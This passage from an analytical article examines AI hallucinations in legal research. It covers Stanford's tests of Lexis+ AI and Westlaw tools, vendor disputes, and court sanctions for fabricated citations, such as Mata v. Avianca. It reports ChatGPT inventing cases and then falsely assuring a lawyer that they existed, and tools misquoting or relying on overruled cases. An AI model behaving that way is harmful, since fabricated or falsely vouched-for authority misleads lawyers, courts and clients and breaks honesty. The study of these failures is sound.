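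People graded every answer, first deciding whether it was correct and, if it was, whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85 per cent of the time.

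| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The usual summary of "17 to 33 per cent" can mislead a buyer, as the last column, calculated from the others, shows. Ask Practical Law AI had the same low rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were wrong or badly sourced.

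GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison probably makes the commercial tools look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", but gave the commercial tools only the question.

The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* graded an answer as incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that didn't matter to the question. Longer answers therefore had more chances to fail, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI answers of Westlaw's length would have failed about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83^(350/219)), so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two products. Ten questions asked for a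 citation in the standard American format, and a missing court or a year off by one counted as a hallucination. Those ten questions could add at most five percentage points to any product's rate.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, did not cover AI-Assisted Research. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, "which is not its intended use". Thomson Reuters' own post, *AI on Trial*, added that the company had designed the product to decline questions outside its source material. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark the paper disputed was about AI-Assisted Research, which the team hadn't tested.

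Magesh and colleagues answered that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results came out. The company says it gave access in the days before publication. The team tested the product in late May, and Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial* (2024), added the results on 30 May. The objection had been fair, since AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. But it also hallucinated about twice as often, so the results did not support the "nearly zero" claim.

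Thomson Reuters then disputed the new figures. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, as saying that internal testing showed about 90 per cent accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise the Stanford result only from 42 to 67 per cent, so different definitions of accuracy explain only part of the gap. The rest must come from easier questions, more lenient grading or both, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the company's test.

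The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem as advertised. They did not present their figures as the error rate in ordinary use, which depends on what customers ask, something only the vendors know.

The parties also disagreed about the word "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often use "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. LexisNexis said in 2024 that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues replied that under such a narrow definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free. Dahn's terms are clearer, but the advertisements had used "hallucination", and a lawyer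 could easily have read them as making a promise about the whole answer.

### Invented cases

Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, as it does invented papers, and the software can also allow links only to documents in the database. The Stanford study doesn't give a separate rate for invented cases, and most of the fabrications it describes in the commercial tools are of other kinds. Westlaw's tool, for example, quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently drawing on a 1996 court decision it had retrieved. But the study also repeats one user's report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

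*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an upgrade has fixed the problem.

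### Overruled cases

Retrieval gives much less protection against overruled cases, because an overruled decision, like a retracted paper, still matches the question. The Stanford team counted reliance on overruled cases as inapplicable authority, a category that also covers the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38 per cent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34 per cent from Ask Practical Law AI and 23 per cent from Westlaw.

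In the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI was asked whether California police may search a car for identification when the driver can't produce any. It answered that a limited search of places where the driver may have hidden a wallet is reasonable. It added that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search, and it cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real and directly relevant. But the California Supreme Court overruled *Arturo D.* in *Lopez*, so the tool cited the case that abolished the rule as support for it.

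This is an easy mistake for a retrieval system to make. A court that overrules a case usually first explains the old rule, and that explanation may match the question better than the passage that rejects it. If the model receives only the explanation, the old rule appears under the name of a valid case. Whether a test records the mistake depends on what it scores:

| Score | Result for the *Arturo D.* answer |
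|---|---|
| The cited cases exist | Pass |
| The cited cases are relevant | Pass |
| The linked case is still good law | Pass, because the link goes to *Lopez* |
| The statement of law is correct (Stanford) | Fail |
| The source supports the statement (Stanford) | Not scored, because the answer had already failed |
| Every case relied on is still good law on this point | Fail |

The Stanford grading therefore recorded the mistake as an incorrect answer. If the tool had stated the current law correctly but cited *Arturo D.* for it, the grading would have recorded the same mistake under the other heading, as a correct answer with an unsuitable source. A buyer who wants to know how often a tool relies on overruled cases needs the score in the last row, which neither heading provides.

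The same thing happened in a trial run that the team left out of its results. Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, and cited a valid case that described it. The citation carried a positive signal from Shepard's, the Lexis citator.

In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case, which made the error harder to detect. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the software removed the citation that could have alerted the reader but left the invalid rule in the answer. A tool has to check sources before the model writes, or at least remove the sentence along with the citation.

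Tools can also generate false claims that a case was overruled. Westlaw's tool generated an answer in which a Nebraska court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can reverse such a decision, and the Nebraska court hadn't mentioned the case. A lawyer who believed the answer would have discarded a valid precedent, which is a false rejection.

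*Arturo D.* also raises the question of whether a model can recognise an overruling when given the right opinion. In an early test from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, a model only has to say whether a short passage overrules an earlier decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) set a harder task. They took 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later majority explicitly overruled the earlier case, and gave five models the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long.

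The researchers asked each model which cases the opinion had overruled, and whether the opinion had overruled a particular case. They then reversed the names and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

| Model (2025) | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
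| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings and answered "unknown" for three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Gemini correctly named the overruled cases for 173 pairs but confirmed only 100, so for at least 73 pairs it answered one wording of the question correctly but not the other. This inconsistency suggests that the scores depend on the question format as well as the model's understanding of the opinion.

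GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases for 82 per cent of the pairs in which the later decision dated from 1954 or after, but for only 35 per cent of the 17 pairs in which the later decision dated from before 1882. Some answers marked wrong were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, for instance, and a model that named only one got no credit.

The test has no pairs in which a later case discussed an earlier one without overruling it, so it can't measure how often a model would wrongly discard valid law. A model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score on the impossible version. The test also supplies the overruling opinion, which a research tool has to find for itself. Even the best of these models is a poor substitute for a citator, which has already identified the overruling opinion and recorded the result.

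Answer keys go out of date as well. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the law can bar someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The graders marked this as a hallucination because the tool's own source reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Rahimi*, and the same answer would now be broadly right. Each question in a legal test therefore needs a date, and someone has to recheck the answers before reusing the test.

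### False premises in the question

The commercial tools did best on questions that contained a mistake. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional interference can, and cited supporting cases. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to 6 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 3 per cent of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's.

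These results are encouraging but rest on only 22 questions. Ten were requests for cases supporting absurd propositions, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels. Lawyers' real misunderstandings are usually more plausible. The grading was also lenient, since "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct for these questions alone.

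One failure shows how retrieval can make a false premise look true. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge", which appears nine times in that short order, and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. An ordinary database search for the judge's name would correctly have found nothing.

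### Real cases that do not support the answer

The most varied errors in the Stanford study involved real cases that the tools misread. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. It also attributed the defendant's position in *Bragg v. Linden Research* to the court, which had only reported it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

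In each of these cases, the search had found a relevant document, but the model lacked, or failed to use, information about the passage's role within it. A judicial opinion sets out each side's arguments, the lower court's reasoning and rules the court goes on to reject, often in the same confident style as the court's own conclusion. Databases often store dissents in the same file as the majority opinion, and a dissent may discuss the relevant point at greater length. If the software cuts the file into passages without labelling who is speaking, the model may present a dissenting judge's view as the holding.

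The tools can also misreport the level of the court. Westlaw's tool presented a ruling by three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as the court's position, although a larger group of its judges had since overruled it. Lexis+ AI described a trial court's rule on lawyers' fees as a rule for appeals courts.

A hallucinated answer could have more than one cause. Poor search contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 28 per cent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 per cent of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI would therefore have gained more from better search, and Westlaw from a better model. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so reasoning errors may have fallen the most, but no published retest of these products confirms this.

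Two 2026 papers try to measure this kind of error more precisely. *When Citations Mislead?* classifies individual claims as supported, refuted or not found, which separates a case that contradicts the answer from one that doesn't address it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that a test should also check whether the source has authority for the particular court and date. The *Arturo D.* answer would fail that test because of its source's status.

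Software that checks citations also has trouble detecting these errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors and had an F1 score of 55.0 per cent. Together, these scores imply that only about 41 per cent of its flags were correct. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models had trouble with the subtler errors. A lawyer could use such a checker to decide which citations to read first, but most of its flags would be false.

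### Newer products and who tests them

People still quote the Stanford figures as if they described current products. In June 2026 UNC Law Library wrote in the present tense that legal tools with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, and cited *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer had used a commercial tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study tested older versions. LexisNexis had released a second version of Lexis+ AI by the time the preprint appeared.

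The main later comparison comes from Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents but not legal research. *VLAIR* (2025), published in October, tested ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy, meaning a correct answer with no incorrect elements, made up half of the score.

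The four products scored within four points of one another and above the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In a press release, Alexi reported its own accuracy as 80 per cent, against 71 per cent for the lawyers, and claimed to be 8 per cent more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law (cases and statutes). The lawyers' score provides a human comparison, which the Stanford study lacked. But at 80 per cent accuracy, one answer in five still contains an error, and a combined score doesn't show how many of those errors were overruled cases.

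It is unclear who paid for the Vals test, but vendors had considerable control over what it revealed. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

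The Stanford researchers declared no conflicts of interest apart from one member's advisory work for AI companies. They wanted professional bodies or other independent parties to run such tests. They released half of their questions and kept a random half private so that developers couldn't train their models on the whole set. Someone could use the released questions to repeat the test on today's Lexis and Westlaw products, but the publishers restrict automated access, and people would have to enter the questions and grade the answers by hand.

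## How fabricated citations reached the courts, and what judges did

The Stanford researchers graded answers before anyone relied on them, while court orders record what happens when a lawyer copies a false answer into a brief and signs it. The orders are a poor guide to how often this happens. But judges can make lawyers testify and hand over their chat logs, so the orders show in unusual detail how an invented case gets past the people who should stop it.

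### *Mata v. Avianca*, step by step

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers on international flights two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused this time limit. His firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and used a research service with only limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

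The sanctions order by Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) reproduces what Schwartz typed. He first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it replied in general terms without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, in requests worded as if such cases existed. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

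Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief on 1 March. LoDuca checked the style and read none of the cases. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. Castel could not tell whether he searched before the brief or in April, but either way Schwartz then submitted papers that relied on the case and did not mention the failed search.

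On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca passed their filing on to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz later testified that he had assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to access. Castel also searched, could not find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. The two then filed texts that ChatGPT had written, attributing them to an unnamed "online database". Anyone who read even the opening passages of the *Varghese* text would have had reason to doubt it, because it starts as a wrongful death claim and turns into a complaint about an overbooked flight. It also breaks off without a conclusion.

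Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was on Westlaw and Lexis. He was asking the same program that had invented the case, so its answer did not verify that the case existed. His account of the exchange later changed. In a May affidavit he presented it as an assurance that had misled him, but in a June declaration he presented it as confirming his suspicions. He also described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, then conceded at the hearing that it had been his research.

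On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge falsely credited with a fake opinion. He did not object to lawyers using AI. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply in March. The rule he applied limits a sanction to what will deter a repetition, and he took into account the heavy publicity the case had already attracted.

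### Other routes into a brief

In *Mata*, a lawyer asked a chatbot for cases. Later orders describe fabricated citations reaching the courts by less direct routes, some through firms that had tried to keep AI out.

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerns an immigration firm that said it prohibited generative AI. Law graduates not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments, and the firm's lawyers did not normally check their citations. One asylum brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. The firm's brief for another client also cited "Eduardo", with the same volume and page number. Either a model had produced the citation twice or someone had copied it from one brief to the other.

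An Oregon lawyer whose office also had a policy against AI research gave a different account. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, he said the office had used AI only to outline the arguments. He said his staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, so they tried ordinary search engines and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis. If this is accurate, nobody in the office asked a chatbot for a case. As in *Mata*, the lack of results in a legal database was a warning, and the people searching turned to a less reliable source.

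Sometimes the client supplies the fabrications. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon, the judge concluded that the client herself had probably drafted the briefs with AI. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a summary of the orders by a company that sells legal data, nobody explained what had happened. The High Court in London dealt with a similar case in June 2025, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, heard together with *Ayinde v Haringey*. The client had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

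Fabricated quotations can also come from a tool made for lawyers. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant on Westlaw, to produce a first draft of a criminal appeal. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The court identified three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, though the sources were all real. One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, but, as in the Stanford test, the legal database behind the tool did not prevent them.

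In each of these cases, a lawyer cited authorities he had not properly read. A ban on AI or a list of approved products does not address that, and may make it worse if the person signing the filing takes the policy as a reason not to read the authorities.

### What the count of cases can show

Courts and journalists usually cite a list of decisions about fabricated citations maintained by Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar and data scientist in Paris. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill (2026) downloaded the data two days later and found that 885 of the American entries involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 covered.

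Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists 2,184 decisions, not all of which imposed sanctions. It includes decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

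In a version of the list from late January 2026, 21 of the 50 most recent decisions led to a warning. Charlotin recorded the AI tool only as "Implied" for 44 of the 50. In one of the 50 decisions, a lawyer had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the judge refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was inadvertent.

The list also doesn't help much in comparing tools. About four in five entries involving American lawyers don't name a tool. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Comparing the tools' risks would also require knowing how many lawyers use each one.

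The total also cannot give an error rate, because no one knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the list omits fabrications that no one noticed. Only two of the 50 January entries mention overturned case law, although relying on the wrong authority was a common fault in the Stanford test. Lawyers cited overruled cases long before AI, so a judge who finds one has little reason to suspect a chatbot. The list is good evidence that fabricated citations keep reaching courts, but it would miss most instances in which a tool presented overruled cases as current law.

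### Real cases, false quotations

A false quotation from a real case takes longer to find than an invented case, which an opponent can expose with a single search. Several judges think such quotations are becoming more common. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that fabrications now often appear as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

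In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit panel listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief. The brief cited one case as reversing a sanctions award that the court had actually affirmed. Similarly, the Sixth Circuit brief in *Farris* said that the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. In Oregon, *Williams v. Honl* (2026) describes a brief that attributed fabricated quotations and propositions of law to real cases.

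Tools that retrieve documents would produce this pattern, because they can supply the name of a real case while the model still writes the words. In the January sample from Charlotin's list, however, 47 of the 50 decisions still involved at least one invented case, and only ten involved a false quotation from a case. Differences in detection may explain much of this gap. If courts and opponents catch most invented cases but few false quotations, invented cases would appear more often on the list even if false quotations were more common in briefs.

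In *LNU*, fixing the first kind of error left the second in place. When the firm's lawyers found that "Eduardo" and "Lay" did not exist, they asked the court to substitute *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Both cases are real, but neither supported the points the brief needed it to support. The Ninth Circuit panel thought such inaccuracies might do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because some are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning.

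### Who noticed the errors

Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to attack the other's authorities, and in *Mata* and *Couvrette* the opposing lawyers challenged the citations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out fabricated quotations and misstated holdings in a federal government lawyer's brief, and the court's own review confirmed both.

But opponents often miss these errors. In *LNU*, the government did not mention the fake cases, and one of the firm's own lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing. The judges then found the false quotations and more invented cases in the firm's other briefs. In a case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge identified eight citations that were inaccurate, were irrelevant to the jurisdiction or did not support the argument. He then waited for the other side's response, which flagged one false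 quotation.

In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because the lawyer had submitted a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then read the brief closely and found the false quotations. They might still have found them if he had renamed the file, but they would have had less reason to look.

The adversarial check fails if both sides make the same mistake. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed citations invented by AI in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi fee dispute between a lawyer and the city. Judge Sharion Aycock responded in June 2026 by taking all four lawyers off the case. She also banned the two from outside Mississippi from appearing in her district for two years.

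Some fabricated citations have also got past judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as American trial judges often ask the winning side to do. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

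Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case in New Jersey contained false quotations and misstated outcomes, and Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named the wrong parties and misquoted state law. Lawyers noticed the errors in both rulings. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The arrangement resembles the one in *LNU*, where a junior person drafted the document and a senior one issued it.

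People can misreport a source without AI. In a passage warning lawyers about inaccuracies, the *LNU* order attributes the Stanford study's 17 per cent error rate to Westlaw and its 33 per cent rate to Lexis, but the study found the reverse. Nothing suggests that AI caused the mistake, and it doesn't affect the ruling, but a lawyer who quoted the order without checking the study would repeat it.

### Penalties and candour

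Judges have repeatedly written that the lawyer's conduct after the fabricated citations were discovered affected the penalty. The outcomes in the leading cases only partly support this.

| Case | Who raised the problem | How the lawyers responded | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Opponent | Stood by the fakes and gave false explanations | $5,000 |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | Court | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
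| *Farris* (2026) | Court | Admitted using AI when asked | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
| *LNU* (2026) | One of the firm's lawyers, then the court | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each, six-month suspension from the court |
| *Couvrette* (2025–26) | Opponent | Deleted the fakes without explaining them | $110,204 between two lawyers, client's claims dismissed |

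The lawyer in *Fletcher* first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". Elrod's panel searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations there. Two other sources on her list were AI products. The panel wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The *LNU* panel also tied the severity of its discipline, including the suspension, to a lack of candour. One of the lawyers there had denied three times at the hearing that AI was involved, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

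Yet the candid lawyer in *Farris*, who had no disciplinary record in 40 years, may well have lost more money than the evasive one in *Fletcher*, because he went unpaid for the whole appeal. The two courts were dealing with different harms. *Farris* was a criminal case with a publicly funded lawyer, whose client must now wait for another lawyer to write new briefs. Candour seems to influence judges, but these few cases differ in too many ways to show how much.

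Of the roughly $110,000 in *Couvrette*, $94,704, or about 86 per cent, was the opponents' legal fees. The fine was $15,500, made up of $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations, a scale the judge borrowed from the Oregon Court of Appeals. In *Mata*, Avianca did not ask for its fees. Much of the gap between the $5,000 in *Mata* and the $110,000 in *Couvrette* therefore reflects whether the opponents asked for their fees, rather than a twentyfold rise in severity.

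The *Couvrette* judge also dismissed the client's claims permanently. The lead lawyer had filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were cited to support, and in one place he had removed only the quotation marks. The judge called this an attempted "coverup". The lawyer has since told the court that he never used AI, and in July 2026 the plaintiffs appealed against later rulings in the case.

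The Oregon scale leaves room for leniency. It set a minimum of $16,500 for the lawyer whose staff had used search engines, but the court imposed only $10,000, citing his detailed explanation and new office procedures. However, Law & Crime reports that he did not address the fake citations for seven months after the opposing lawyers told him about them in April 2025.

Judges also differ over how far responsibility extends beyond the person who made the error. In a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 in sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. In April 2026, by contrast, a California judge fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague, according to Bloomberg Law's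 *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

English courts have relied more on professional regulators. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homelessness case, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist, and the council's lawyers reported that they could not find them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The High Court then held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but referred her to her regulator instead. She denied having used AI. The court didn't need to decide whether she had, since the alternative was that she had included the fake citations deliberately.

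The harshest American sanctions end the case, which penalizes the client for the lawyer's conduct. In New York, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against a company in a trademark dispute, so it lost without a trial. Its lawyer had cited nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations in court filings three times, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*. A Florida federal court dismissed *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), one of eight related cases in which the same lawyer admitted using AI without checking the results.

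In *Fletcher* and *LNU*, by contrast, the side whose lawyers had filed the false citations won its appeal, because the judges found enough support for it in the law and the record. A fabricated citation may therefore not affect the result, although the court and the opponent still spend time exposing it.

### Whether sanctions deter

When *Mata* made headlines in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. By May 2025, Charlotin's list had 116 cases (Willison, 2025). At the end of that year it had about 712, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and it has tripled since. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

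The repeat offenders seem to show that sanctions don't work. Eight months before the *Fletcher* decision, a different federal judge found that the same lawyer had acted recklessly in another case and warned her that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. The New York lawyer was caught three times in a single lawsuit. The lawyers in *LNU* were already facing possible disbarment when one of them, in another case, filed a correction that again described invented citations only as "errors".

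Low fines may be part of the reason. A lawyer who coldly weighed the risk would be put off only if

p × F > S

where p is the chance of being caught, F the penalty and S the value of the time saved. Suppose that skipping the reading saves ten hours worth $300 each. Even if the lawyer were certain of getting caught, the median penalty of $3,000 would only cancel out the saving. With the *Couvrette* total, a chance of about 3 per cent would be enough to put the lawyer off. The *Couvrette* judge reasoned along these lines when he added legal fees to the fine, observing that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living."

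The calculation leaves out suspension, lost clients and being named in later articles on the subject, all of which could harm a lawyer far more than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers know what they are risking. Schwartz testified that he did not think ChatGPT could invent a case. The partners in *LNU* said they believed their ban on AI had dealt with the danger. Fear of a penalty won't make lawyers check a citation they don't suspect, though news of other people's penalties might make them suspicious.

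Alternatively, lawyers may have become more careful while AI use has grown even faster. Entries involving American lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If the number of briefs prepared with AI rose by more than that, the share containing fabrications fell. Judges and opponents also look harder for fabrications than they did in 2023, and more people send Charlotin cases. These changes would raise the count even if individual lawyers were making fewer mistakes.

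The recent pace gives this reading some support. The list grew by fewer than three decisions a day between late May and late December 2025, by a little over five a day from then until mid-May 2026, and by five a day from then until 10 October. AI use presumably kept rising over those months, so a steady pace in 2026 could mean that the rate per filing was falling. It could also mean that judges had stopped writing about every instance, or that one researcher can add only so many cases a day.

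The delay between filing and decision makes the count even harder to interpret. The Oregon lawyer's opponents warned him in April 2025, and the court fined him in March 2026. Some 2026 decisions therefore concern briefs filed before the heavier penalties existed, and any effect of *LNU* and *Couvrette* on lawyers' behaviour will appear in the list only gradually.

Sanctions on lawyers may have no effect on the largest group, people without a lawyer, who account for 59 per cent of the American entries. They have no licence to lose and little reason to follow the legal press, and courts tend to treat them gently. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on them. A rise in their entries would not be evidence of whether fines deter lawyers.

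The repeat offenders show that a warning or a small fine does not stop some people. But they are also the people most likely to appear in court orders, while a lawyer who started checking citations after reading about *Mata* leaves no record of the change. To find out how many lawyers did this, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

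## Checking a legal citation before anyone relies on it

A few searches in a full legal database would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, but not the false quotations and misstated holdings in later briefs. A thorough check therefore has several steps, and the first ones are quick enough to apply to every citation.

An American case citation contains most of the details a checker needs in one line. After the name *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, for example, a lawyer might write 227 F.3d 343, 350 (6th Cir. 2000). The decision starts on page 343 of volume 227 of the Federal Reporter's third series, a printed collection of appeals court decisions. The cited passage is on page 350, and the Sixth Circuit decided the case in 2000. Decisions that aren't printed in a reporter often have a database number instead, such as 2026 WL 318355 on Westlaw.

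### Finding the case by number and by name

The checker looks up the citation number, then searches separately for the parties' names, because a real number can be paired with an invented name. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes several examples from *Whiting v. City of Athens*, including a brief that cited "Jones v. Hamilton County" at 29 F.4th 647, 655. Those numbers lead to two unrelated Tenth Circuit cases, so software that checked only whether the numbers exist would pass the citation.

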